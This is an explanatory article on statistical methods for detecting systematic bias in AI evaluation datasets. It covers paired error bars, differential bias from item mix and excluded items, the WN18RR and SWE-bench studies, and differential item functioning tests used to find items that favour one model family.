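# Detecting systematic bias in evaluation datasets that distorts model comparisons

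## What it means for a test set to favour one model

Developers, researchers and buyers compare AI models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets together with one or more metrics and a way of combining the results. Every model takes the same test, a person or a program grades the answers, and a table ranks the models by score. The ranking can mislead even when nobody has cheated, because the questions may happen to suit one model or the grader may prefer one model's style. Such an error is systematic, meaning that anyone who rebuilt the dataset in the same way would get the same error. Methods for detecting systematic errors come largely from statistics and educational testing.

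### From items to a ranking

An item is one question, prompt or task in an evaluation dataset. SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted test of programming ability, has 500 items, each a real GitHub issue from a software project. The system under test writes a patch, and an automatic harness runs the project's tests on it. An item counts 1 if the patch resolves the issue and 0 if it does not, and the system's score is the mean over all items (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026). In July 2026 the two leading systems had each resolved 396 of the 500 issues, a score of 79.2%.

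Taking the mean gives every item the same weight. If 40% of the items test one kind of task, that kind of task carries 40% of the weight in the score, whether or not anyone chose that proportion.

Sorting models by score gives a ranking. To compare two rankings of the same models, such as those from an old and a corrected version of a dataset, we compare the order of each pair of models. A reversal is a pair whose order differs between the two versions. It is established when the score differences on both versions exceed sampling noise. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, uses "reversal" only for established cases and counts other changes of sign separately. The distinction matters most for near ties, pairs of models at most one percentage point apart, because their order changes easily.

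Kendall's tau summarises the agreement between two rankings in one number. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and -1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Swapping the top two of ten models changes the order of only one of the 45 pairs and lowers tau from 1 to 0.96, so two rankings can have a very high tau and still put different models first.

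### From votes to a ranking

Many tasks have no answer key. There is no single correct cover letter. For these, a person (or another model) looks at two outputs for the same prompt and votes for the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the pile of votes into one strength score per competitor. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

the logistic function of the difference in strengths. Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives the stronger model 73%, a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means searching for the strengths under which the votes actually cast are most probable. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, and two models that never met can still be ranked through opponents they share.

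*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that reducing all the pairwise results to one strength number per model, as the Elo ratings used in chess also do, loses information. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no three strengths can reproduce those results. A model's strength is also an average over the prompts submitted and the people who voted, and on a live leaderboard the visitors determine both.

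### Sampling noise

Any dataset holds a limited number of items, and a different draw would have given slightly different scores. Suppose exactly one of A and B is right on 20% of 1,000 items. If each item counts as +1 when only A is right, -1 when only B is right and 0 otherwise, the mean is the measured gap in accuracy. For two models of about equal strength, these values have a variance of about 0.2, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.2/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A 95% interval then extends roughly 2.8 points either side of the measured gap.

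The calculation works item by item because both models answered the same items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended such paired differences when results on question-and-answer benchmarks rarely included error bars. Strong models tend to solve the same items, and this overlap cancels out of the difference. If both models in the example score 70%, treating their scores as independent gives a standard error of about 2 points instead of 1.4. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, also gives the formula for how many items a comparison needs. If the models disagree on 20% of items, an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gap at the usual 5% significance level requires about 15,700 items, which is more than most benchmarks have.

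By this standard, Kotawala found that 11 of 40 pairwise comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open models, were too close for the dataset to resolve. So were 4 of the 9 comparisons between adjacently ranked models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions. Plain significance testing gives similar results. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine models on MMLU, the older exam that MMLU-Pro is based on, and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

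SWE-bench Verified is a more extreme case. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies an exact McNemar test to the published per-task results for each pair of adjacent systems in the top thirty. The test takes the tasks that only one of the two systems solved and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. It found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs, although the thirty scores span 8.8 points. The median number of tasks that only one system solved was 61, and the median gap between neighbours was one task. With 61 such tasks, a significant result would require a split of about 39 to 22, which is a gap of 17 tasks or 3.4 points.

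This does not prove that the thirty systems are equally good, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it does. Systems further apart in the table are often distinguishable. Of the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 pass the uncorrected test and 41 still pass after a strict correction for multiple testing. On the larger Test split of SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and scores ranging from 0.2% to 52.6%, the method distinguished 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found no distinguishable neighbours on any of the other published benchmarks it checked, but it used reported totals and an unpaired test, which is less sensitive.

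A SWE-bench score also depends on the model's scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control logic around it. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds it used. A gap between two entries may therefore come from their scaffolds rather than from the models or the dataset.

### Shared error and differential bias

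Noise shrinks as items accumulate. Systematic error does not, but only some systematic error matters for a comparison. Call the full set of tasks that a claim such as "model A is better" covers its target population. Then

measured gap = gap on the target population + (error in A's score − error in B's score) + sampling noise.

If wrong labels lower every model's score by five points, the bracketed term is zero. Models that deserved 80 and 76 get 75 and 71, and their ranking doesn't change. Usually the effect is slightly uneven, because a model can only lose a point on an item it would otherwise have got right. With 5% of the labels wrong at random, an 80 becomes a 76 and a 60 becomes a 57, which narrows the gap but leaves the ranking the same.

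Differential bias is a systematic error that moves one model's score more than another's, so it can change their order. Real faults in a grading scheme tend to combine it with bias that shifts all models' scores equally. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, so that incorrect patches that had previously passed now failed. Scores fell by 14.56 points on average, and four of the top five agents changed rank. An earlier correction, *UTBoost* (2025), added test cases and repaired the program that reads the test results, which changed 11 of 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on the smaller Lite version.

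Tests can also be too strict, rejecting sound patches over details that the issue never asked for. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) recalculated the Verified table, generously counting as a success every failure on its flagged tasks that relaxed tests would overturn. Each of the nineteen highest-scoring submissions gained at least 33 tasks (6.6 points), which is error they all share. Some gained up to 21 more tasks (4.2 points), and these uneven gains moved one submission from third place to first and another from joint sixth to second. The new order shows that the grading fault affects submissions unequally, but it does not establish a reversal, because scores on this leaderboard are so close, with the new top three at 439, 438 and 437 tasks.

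A larger dataset reduces sampling error but doesn't remove bias that comes from how the items were made. Suppose models A and B disagree on 20% of items, and the way the items were made gives B an undeserved point. Going from 1,000 items to 100,000 made the same way cuts the standard error of the difference from 1.4 points to 0.14, but the one-point bias remains. The larger dataset can even do harm. If A is truly better by half a point, the biased test puts B ahead by half a point on average. With 1,000 items, B scores higher about 64% of the time, and the wide error bars show that the result is uncertain. With 100,000 items, B scores higher practically every time, and the result looks conclusive.

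### The same two models, a different mix

A dataset can favour one model even if none of its items are faulty. Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on writing, while model B scores 76 and 70. Which model has the higher overall score depends on how much of the test is coding.

| Share of coding items | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.0 | 74.8 |
| about 71% | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| 30% | 66.0 | 71.8 |

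Whether the 80% mix or the 30% mix is wrong depends on the target population. The first row may be a fair test for a software company whose staff mostly write code. But if a publisher with 30% coding work relies on that row, it sees A ahead by 1.2 points when B is ahead by 5.8 on the work it actually has, a differential bias of 7 points. So a dataset is biased only relative to the claim it is used to support.

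Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, did this with real data. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are unevenly distributed across 12 software projects. In the published results, an agent running Claude 4.5 Opus leads one running Doubao-Seed-Code by 79.2% to 78.8%. When each project gets equal weight, the Doubao-Seed-Code agent leads by 78.0% to 76.8%. Among the 45 pairs in the top ten, 38 gaps moved by at least one point and 7 by at least five. These results are very uncertain because some projects contribute few tasks, and Huang could not resolve any of the 45 pairs when treating them as one family of comparisons. Reweighting also shows how far the mix must move, within the kinds of task that both systems attempted, before a lead disappears. In the coding and writing example, the lead disappears when coding falls from 80% to about 71% of the mix,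 a small shift of under nine percentage points.

Current frontier models show the same pattern. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering part. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank the later GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks, but call it bad at software engineering. They state that they are targeting the domains where they expect frontier models to matter most, and they deliberately leave out government and real estate.

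Epoch AI then tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores a model's output by the share of rubric items it meets. The rubric items are the points on which Epoch would judge a human employee's output. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested those two newer models and four others. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

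GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, behind it on software engineering and level with it on tasks from Epoch's own work. The gaps are small, but they suggest that the comparison depends on the kind of tasks tested. They do not alone prove that the index or Epoch's task collection is biased. The index covers what benchmark makers chose to test, Epoch's collection covers the work of one research group, and each could be a fair sample of the work it covers. The grading also differed, since Epoch scored its tasks against a rubric meant for human employees. To call either dataset biased, one would have to state the claim it was used to support and show that its construction changed one model's score more than the other's.

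### Where skew can enter

A test set can begin to favour one model as early as the selection of its items. If the excluded items favour the lower-ranked model strongly enough, that model would rank higher on the full set of candidates. The selection can also depend on how the models perform. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could already do it most of the time. That is sensible if the aim is to track what remains difficult, but it removes an advantage Fable 5.1 had over any rival that could not do the task.

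The source of the prompts can also favour one model. People write about what they know, and Gevers and colleagues cite a finding that 84.9% of the MMLU questions on geographic knowledge concern North America or Europe. That shifts a comparison if one developer's training data covers the rest of the world better than another's. Prompts may also come from a language model, possibly one of those being compared.

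Even when the answer key is correct, unlike in the SWE-bench cases, the questions can contain cues to the answers. In some datasets for testing whether one sentence follows from another, models could partly solve the task using only the second sentence's word choice and length. A model that is better at picking up such cues gains points for a skill the test was not meant to measure.

When human annotators supply the labels or votes, their backgrounds and tastes affect the scores, and a different group might have preferred a different model. AI judges have biases too. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded attempts at web tasks, Huang found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under expert labels, while GPT-4o ranked first under labels from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model also made by OpenAI.

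## Theory: when the items left out of a test could reverse a ranking

Every test set leaves out part of its target population. If the builders draw items at random, the missing ones cause only sampling noise. But builders often apply a rule, such as keeping only products that enough customers have rated, and then the missing items differ systematically from the rest. The models may rank differently on those items, and usually nobody has checked. Simple arithmetic shows how different the comparison would have to be on the missing items to reverse the overall ranking.

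### The break-even threshold

Let W be the share of the target population that the builders left out. A score is a mean over items, so model A's true lead over model B is a weighted average of its leads on the two parts:

true lead = (1 − W) × lead on kept items + W × lead on excluded items.

Now let c be the lead on kept items minus the lead on excluded items, which is the amount by which A's lead shrinks from one part to the other. Substituting gives

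true lead = lead on kept items − W × c.

If A leads on the kept items, the order therefore flips exactly when c is larger than that lead divided by W, a value Li calls the break-even.

Suppose A leads by two points on a test that leaves out half of the population (W = 0.5). The break-even drop in A's lead is 2/0.5 = 4 points, so the ranking reverses only if A trails by more than two points on the excluded half. If W is 0.2, the break-even drop is ten points, and A must trail by more than eight on the excluded items. If W is 0.9, trailing by a quarter of a point is enough.

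Survey statisticians have long used the same identity for people who don't respond. Groves and Couper's *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse* gives an example in which respondents spend $201 a quarter on clothing and nonrespondents spend $501. If 40% of the sample doesn't respond, the survey underestimates average spending by $120. If 5% doesn't respond, the error is $15. When a survey compares two groups, the errors cancel if both groups have the same nonresponse rate and the same gap between respondents and nonrespondents. Two models that take the same test have the same share of items excluded, so only the gap can differ. If both models would score ten points lower on the excluded items, the test overstates both scores by the same amount and ranks the models correctly, however many items the builders left out.

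Social scientists have applied similar reasoning to experiments. Frank and Min (2007) calculated what an unobserved group would have to look like to overturn a finding, and used a Tennessee study of the benefits of small classes as their example.

If nothing is known about the excluded items, A could be right on all of them and B on none, or the other way round. A's lead on the kept items is safe against the worst case only if it exceeds 100 × W/(1 − W) points, where W is the share of the population left out. That is 25 points when W is 0.2, and no lead is large enough once W reaches one half. A two-point lead is safe only if the builders left out less than 2% of the population. Almost every claim about a target population therefore relies on some assumption about the items that nobody scored.

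### When each question loses some of its wrong answers

In some tests, a model ranks a long list of candidates. In link prediction, the model is given an incomplete fact from a knowledge graph (a database of entries connected by relations), such as "a spaniel is a kind of ...". It then ranks every entry in the graph as a possible completion. If the builders leave entries out of the graph, the question stays the same, but the model has fewer wrong answers to rank against the right one.

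Whether the break-even still works depends on the metric. Per-query AUC (area under the curve) is the share of wrong candidates that the model scores below the correct one, with ties counting half. A query's overall AUC is the average of its AUCs on the kept and excluded candidates, weighted by the number of candidates in each group. For example, if the correct answer outscores 90 of 100 kept candidates (90%) and 240 of 300 excluded ones (80%), it outscores 330 of 400 overall, or 82.5%. The identity therefore holds for each query, with W now standing for the excluded share of that query's candidates. If that share varies between queries, averaging over them adds a covariance term, which was below one millionth for the main comparison in Li's experiment.

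Researchers in this field more often rank models by reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the correct answer, or by Hits@k, which is 1 if the correct answer is in the top k and 0 otherwise. Neither metric can be split in this way into a weighted average of its values on the kept and excluded candidates. For example, if one kept candidate and one excluded candidate outrank the correct answer, its reciprocal rank is 1/2 among the kept candidates, 1/2 among the excluded ones and 1/3 among all of them. Any weighted average of the first two values would be 1/2.

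Li uses this to prove that no break-even exists for these metrics. The example has two queries, each with three kept and three excluded wrong candidates. The second and third columns below show how many kept and excluded candidates, respectively, outrank the correct answer, and the remaining columns show the mean reciprocal rank.

| Model | Query 1 (kept, excluded) | Query 2 (kept, excluded) | Kept only | Excluded only | All |
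|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| A2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/5 |

A1 and A2 have the same lead over B on the kept candidates and the same lead on the excluded ones, yet on the full list A1 is worse than B and A2 is better. So no threshold on these two leads can determine which model is better overall, even when both are known exactly. A similar example with four queries shows the same for Hits@k. The problem arises only when the builders remove candidates from within queries. If they drop whole queries instead, the simple identity holds for any metric that averages over queries.

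Even removing incorrect candidates at random can reverse a ranking. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2021) studied the common practice of ranking the correct item against a small random sample instead of the full catalogue. In one example with 10,000 items, recommender A always puts the correct item at position 100, while recommender C puts it at position 2 in one of five cases and much lower in the other four. On the full catalogue, C's average precision, which here equals mean reciprocal rank, is ten times A's (0.101 against 0.010). Against 99 random items, A scores 0.630 and C scores 0.325, because an item at position 100 of 10,000 usually comes first or second in a sample of that size. Averaging over repeated samples doesn't fix this, because the error is in the expected value. AUC ranks the two recommenders the same way with or without sampling, because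 a move from position 101 to 100 changes it as much as a move from 2 to 1.

### How much existing benchmarks leave out

Li calls a construction rule fixed when its outcome doesn't depend on any model's answers, unlike a filter that drops items that selected models get right. To see how much fixed rules exclude, Li audited ten reused benchmarks for link prediction, recommendation and search. In each domain, Li took the benchmarks used by one well-known study or suite. The source data was available for seven of the ten.

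| Benchmark | Unit | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|
| ogbl-citation2 | 2019 papers whose references a model predicts | 20.25% |
| WN18RR | dictionary entries | 63.36% |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | search topics | 73.00% |
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | search topics | 78.50% |
| YAGO3-10 | entities in a knowledge graph | 95.40% |
| Gowalla | pairs of a user and a place | 99.11% |
| Amazon-Book | pairs of a user and a book | 99.97% |

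The percentages are not comparable because their units differ. Counting pairs gives especially extreme figures, because keeping a tenth of the users and a tenth of the books leaves only one pair in a hundred. The other three benchmarks may exclude as much or more. Li could not measure them, in one case because nobody distributes the 2013 source database any more.

Five of the ten benchmarks had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. The ogbl-citation2 benchmark tests a 2019 paper only if at least six of its references are in the graph. FB15k-237 leaves out 71 entities that still had facts of the kinds it covers. Amazon-Book contains only some of the users who pass its stated activity threshold. Readers could not have calculated W for these benchmarks from the documentation, let alone a break-even.

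A large W shows only that a reversal is possible, but there is some evidence that rankings of recommenders do change. In *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, Winter (2025) trained eleven algorithms on five datasets after removing users with few recorded interactions. A threshold of 20 interactions, which the MovieLens datasets use, kept 15% of MovieLens users and under 2% of Yelp users. On test data pruned in the same way, a simple nearest-neighbour method ranked first throughout on three datasets. When Winter restored the missing users to the test data, SimpleX, a newer method, ranked first on those three. But SimpleX's average score was nearly fourteen times as high on the restored data, which is surprising if the restored users are the hard ones, so the change in ranking is weaker evidence than it appears.

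### Checking a stated rule against a release

ScopeCard, the program Li wrote for the audit, takes as input the released benchmark, the source population the user declares, and the evaluation protocol. It first matches the identifiers in the release to those in the source. It stops if fewer than half match, and prints a warning if fewer than 95% match.

The next step is to check whether an entry missing from the release could still appear in the test. If the protocol ranks every entry in the release, an entry outside it can never appear in the test, and W follows from the files. If the release only lists a sample of wrong answers, the files can't show whether the missing answers were excluded, because a rule that admits exactly the listed answers and a random draw from the whole population could produce the same file.

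ScopeCard then tests the construction rule. It counts how often each unit occurs in the source, for example the number of facts about an entity or the number of purchases by a user. From these counts it computes which units four kinds of rule would keep at every threshold from 1 to 40. One kind keeps units that reach the threshold, and another keeps a fact only if the entities at both ends reach it. ScopeCard compares each resulting set with the actual release by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. A value of 1 means the rule reproduces the release exactly, and ScopeCard treats 0.95 or more as approximate reproduction. It checks the stated rule in the same way.

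The stated rule reaches 0.9999 for Gowalla but 0.149 for WN18, the older dataset from which WN18RR takes its entries. The best rule in the search reaches only 0.595 for WN18, so how its builders chose the entries remains unknown.

Li also tested the program on artificial releases built with known rules. Without added noise, it always found the right set of units, but in about a fifth of the runs it returned a different rule that selects the same set. A match therefore shows that a rule describes the release, but the builders may have used a different one. So far, only internal users have tried the program.

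### WN18RR, with the missing entries restored

WN18RR is a link-prediction benchmark made from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and connects those sets by relations such as "is a kind of". Because WordNet is public, Li could recover the entries the benchmark left out. The target population was the 112,199 WordNet entries with at least one link of the benchmark's 11 relation types. The benchmark includes 41,105 of them. The other 71,094 are rarer, and about half of them have only one link in the training data, compared with 8% of the included entries.

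Li trained five established models on the larger graph, five times each, and added a baseline that ranks entries by popularity. These six competitors make 15 pairs. Li scored their answers to the benchmark's 6,266 test queries twice, first against the kept candidates and then against all candidates, so only the list of wrong answers differed. Li fixed the analysis plan before training any model on the larger graph, but recorded it in an internal document rather than a public registry.

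The ranking of one pair of models reversed. DistMult leads ConvE by 0.0057 in AUC on the kept candidates (95% interval 0.0011 to 0.0103) but trails by 0.0104 on the full target (0.0055 to 0.0153). The excluded entries make up 63.37% of the average query's candidates, so the two models would tie on the full target if DistMult's lead were 0.0057/0.6337, or 0.0090, lower on the excluded entries than on the kept ones. The actual drop was 0.0253, nearly three times as large. DistMult's AUC is 0.0042 lower on the excluded entries than on the kept ones, but ConvE's is 0.0211 higher, which accounts for most of the drop and suggests that rare entries are evidently not harder for every model.

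The reversal persisted under several checks. Li restricted the candidates to the right part of speech and, separately, excluded the 35% of queries whose answer appears in reverse in the training data. Both differences remained clearly nonzero each time.

Even so, this is modest evidence. DistMult's lead on the benchmark was distinguishable from zero in only two of the five training runs, whereas ConvE's lead on the target was distinguishable in all five. Li also did not correct the intervals for having examined 15 pairs. A Bonferroni correction, which widens each interval as the number of pairs grows, would make the interval for DistMult's benchmark lead include zero.

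The reversal also depends on the metric. DistMult leads by 0.0146 in mean reciprocal rank on the kept candidates and still leads by 0.0087 on all of them. The choice of metric changes more of the rankings than the missing entries do. On the kept candidates alone, AUC and mean reciprocal rank give different orders for 6 of the 15 pairs of models. TransE has the highest AUC of all the models but the lowest mean reciprocal rank of the five trained ones.

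Finally, Li reweighted the excluded entries to match the kept ones in degree, the number of links an entry has in the training data. DistMult then leads by 0.0034, with an interval that includes zero, so the reversal disappears. ConvE leads only if rare words count in proportion to how many there are in WordNet, which someone building a tool for everyday vocabulary might reasonably not want.

The evidence elsewhere is mixed. Li cites earlier work on predicting where cells chemically modify proteins, in which replacing the benchmark's artificial negative examples with reconstructed ones reversed a model's improvement in seven of eight tasks. In a test of which drugs bind to which proteins, every model did worse on the excluded negatives, but the order of the two trained models stayed the same. Li also examined SWE-bench Lite, whose builders used a scope rule to choose 300 of SWE-bench's 2,294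 programming tasks. Here W is 0.87, and results exist for the full set. Between Lite and the full set, 4 of 276 pairs of systems changed order. Random subsets of the same size typically change the order of 1 to 9 pairs, and Li established no reversal.

### Why reweighting cannot fill the gap

If a test under-represents a kind of item but still includes some, an analyst can give those items more weight so that the mix resembles the target population. In the earlier example of coding and writing, the test with 80% coding tasks still contains writing tasks, so an analyst can raise their weight, just as a leaderboard can reweight votes by prompt topic. If the builders had excluded all writing tasks, no weighting of the coding tasks would show that model B is better at writing.

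Survey weights have the same limit. A statistician weights each respondent by 1 divided by that person's chance of selection, so someone with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. A person with no chance of selection would have a weight of 1/0, which is undefined, and would have given no answer to weight. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) likewise assumes common support, meaning that the kinds of patient in the target population also occur in the selected data. A rule that always excludes some kind of patient breaks that assumption. Li could reweight the rare WordNet entries only after recovering and scoring them.

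An analyst could still extrapolate, for instance by measuring how a model's lead changes between entities with 50 facts and entities with 10, and extending the trend to entities with 3. But the analyst cannot tell from the kept items whether the trend continues.

### What labels on the excluded items add

The break-even is how large a hidden change would have to be to reverse the ranking. To find out whether such a change exists, researchers need correct answers for the excluded items and the models' scores on them. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, a report on nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey, describes the same difficulty in surveys, where researchers know what share of people did not respond but not what those people would have answered.

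Labelling a random sample of the excluded items is often enough to rule out a reversal. In the example of the two-point lead, suppose A also leads by two points on the excluded items, and exactly one of the models is right on 20% of them. When W is 0.5, the sample has to rule out a two-point deficit for A on the excluded items, which takes about 480 labelled items at the usual 95% confidence level. When W is 0.2, it has to rule out an eight-point deficit, which takes about 80. These figures leave out the uncertainty in A's lead on the kept items, so a real study would need somewhat more.

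Measuring the size of the bias can take far more data than ruling out a reversal. In the clothing example, Groves and Couper calculate that detecting the bias takes 7 nonrespondents when 40% of people are missing and they spend $300 more than the rest, but 20,408 when 5% are missing and they spend $27 more.

The compute needed also depends on the kind of model. A language model can answer the excluded questions without retraining. Models such as ConvE and DistMult learn a separate set of numbers for each entry and cannot score an entry they never saw in training, so Li had to retrain them on the larger graph. The whole WN18RR experiment took 187 GPU-hours.

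## Response records: finding items that favour one model family

Finding what builders left out of a test takes new labels and new runs. The items they kept take less work to study because many benchmark operators publish a response matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer.

Two models with nearly equal total scores can get very different items right. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks with 5,761 items. OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B scores 64.97% and Smaug Llama-3-70B scores 64.85%, a difference of seven answers. Yet one leads on ordering adjectives and the other on logic puzzles about three objects.

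Both models derive from Meta's Llama 3, so they belong to the same model family, meaning models that share a developer's base model or lineage. If such differences also exist between families, with some items favouring Llama models and others favouring Alibaba's Qwen models, the choice of items can determine which family scores higher. Educational testers have the same worry about groups of pupils, and their methods for finding the items responsible need only the response matrix and a group label for each row.

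### Ability and easiness

Item response theory (IRT) is a set of statistical models that estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty from the response matrix. The simplest is the Rasch model. It works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and says that

log-odds that a model gets an item right = the model's ability + the item's easiness.

A model with ability 1 has log-odds of 1.5 of answering an item with easiness 0.5 correctly, which is an 82% chance. On a harder item with easiness −1, the log-odds are 0 and the chance is 50%. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with an item in place of one opponent. The zero point is again arbitrary, because adding 1 to every ability and subtracting 1 from every easiness changes none of the chances.

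The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter version drops that assumption and gives each item a discrimination as well:

log-odds = discrimination × (ability − difficulty).

Suppose two models have abilities 0 and 1, and an item has difficulty 0.5. If the item's discrimination is 2, the models have a 27% and 73% chance of answering correctly. If its discrimination is 0.5, the chances are 44% and 56%, so the item gives little evidence about which model is better. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Multidimensional versions give each model several abilities and each item a weight for each ability.

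An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when models from different families have different chances of answering it correctly despite having the same estimated ability. To represent DIF, the Rasch formula for the log-odds must include a third term that depends on both the item and the family.

Two families can score differently on an item that has no DIF. Suppose 100 models from family X and 100 from family Y answer an item that weak models get right 40% of the time and strong models 80% of the time, whatever their family. If 80 of the X models are strong but only 20 of the Y models are, X models get the item right 72 times and Y models only 48 times. The gap arises only because X has more strong models. Items with DIF can also cancel out. If ten items help X and ten others help Y by the same amount, two equally strong families will have the same average score.

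### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test is a widely used check for DIF that needs only counts. The analyst sorts the models into bands of similar ability and compares the families within each band. Suppose each family has 50 models in a low band and 50 in a high band, and they answer one item as follows.

| Ability band | X right | X wrong | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
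| Low | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| High | 45 | 5 | 40 | 10 |

In each band, the test multiplies the number of right answers from X by the number of wrong answers from Y, then divides by the number of models in the band. This gives 30 × 30/100 = 9 for the low band and 45 × 10/100 = 4.5 for the high band, or 13.5 in total. The same calculation with X's wrong answers and Y's right answers gives 4 and 2, or 6 in total. The pooled odds ratio is 13.5/6 = 2.25 in favour of X. At that ratio, an X model has a 69% chance of success on this item when an equally able Y model has a 50% chance.

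X's advantage is 20 percentage points in the low band and 10 in the high band, but the odds ratio is 2.25 in both. The family term for this item in the Rasch formula would be roughly 0.81, the logarithm of 2.25.

To judge whether chance could explain the result, the test compares X's right answers with the number expected if the item favoured neither family. X has half the models in each band, so it should have half of the 50 right answers in the low band and half of the 85 in the high band, or 67.5 in total. It has 75, an excess of 7.5, which is about 2.4 standard errors. A difference this large would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time.

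Because bands are crude, the X models in a band may still be somewhat stronger than the Y models in it, and the difference will look like DIF. The test can also miss an item that favours X among weak models and Y among strong ones, because the opposite effects cancel out. Logistic regression, another method explained in *Differential Item Functioning*, an online tutorial on test statistics, avoids both problems by predicting success from ability as a continuous number, from family, and from the interaction between the two.

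### Matching on a score that the suspect items helped to produce

An analyst usually estimates a model's ability from the same test that is being checked for bias. Suppose 20 of 100 items unfairly raise family X's accuracy by 25 percentage points. An X model that would score 60% without the bias then scores 60% on the 80 fair items and 85% on the 20 biased ones, or 65% overall. The analyst matches it with a Y model that scores 65% on both sets. The Y model leads by 5 points on the fair items, so those 80 items appear to favour Y. On the biased items, X's advantage appears to be 20 points when it is really 25.

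Purification deals with this by removing the flagged items from the matching score, re-estimating ability from the rest, and retesting every item. In the example, removing the 20 biased items lowers the X model's matching score to 60%. It is now compared with Y models that also score 60%, so the fair items show no gap and the biased ones show the full 25 points. Real analyses take several rounds because the first round flags some fair items and misses some biased ones.

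The items that remain in the matching score serve as anchors, which the analyst assumes have no DIF. Chen, Li and colleagues point out that a real difference in ability between the groups confounds the analysis, and many methods therefore require the analyst to know some anchors in advance. Some such assumption is unavoidable because the zero point of the ability scale is arbitrary. If every item gave family X the same undeserved boost in log-odds, the fitted abilities of the X models would be higher and no item would stand out. DIF methods can therefore find only items that favour a family more than the rest of the test does, not a bias spread evenly over the whole test.

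Testing many items adds false alarms. At the usual 5% level, a 400-item test with no DIF would still produce about 20 flags, and the 12,032 items of MMLU-Pro would produce about 600. A strict correction for 400 tests requires a chance probability below about 0.0125%, so the item with the odds ratio of 2.25, whose chance probability was 1.5%, would no longer be flagged. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

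### Near ties scored again on low-DIF items

Flagged items matter for a comparison only if they change its result. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested whether they do, using thousands of open models' stored answers to five benchmarks. Besides MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH, they used HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and WinoGrande, in which it works out what an ambiguous word refers to. They grouped the models into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

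They first split the models into two halves, keeping all models from the same owner (the account that uploaded them) together. They used one half to choose the items and ranked the models in the other half on those items, then swapped the halves. This kept chance patterns in a model's own answers from influencing which items it was scored on.

Zheng and Yang estimated many abilities for each model. They chose the number of abilities by how well the resulting estimates predicted held-out answers, without using the family labels, and ended up with between 8 and 128. They then added an effect for each of the five families to each item and measured the size of the item's DIF as the difference between the highest and lowest effects. If the highest effect is +0.6 and the lowest is −0.4, the item's DIF is 1.0.

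Zheng and Yang next kept the half of the items with the least DIF. Choosing that half from the whole benchmark could have changed the test's mix of subjects or its difficulty, so they divided each subject or task into up to four levels of easiness, kept half of the items at each level, and weighted them so that every level counted as much as before. They ran three rounds of purification.

Some models with close scores swap ranks even when they are scored on a random half of a test. As a control, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of items from each subject and difficulty level. They then looked at pairs of models from different owners and families that nearly tied on the full benchmark.

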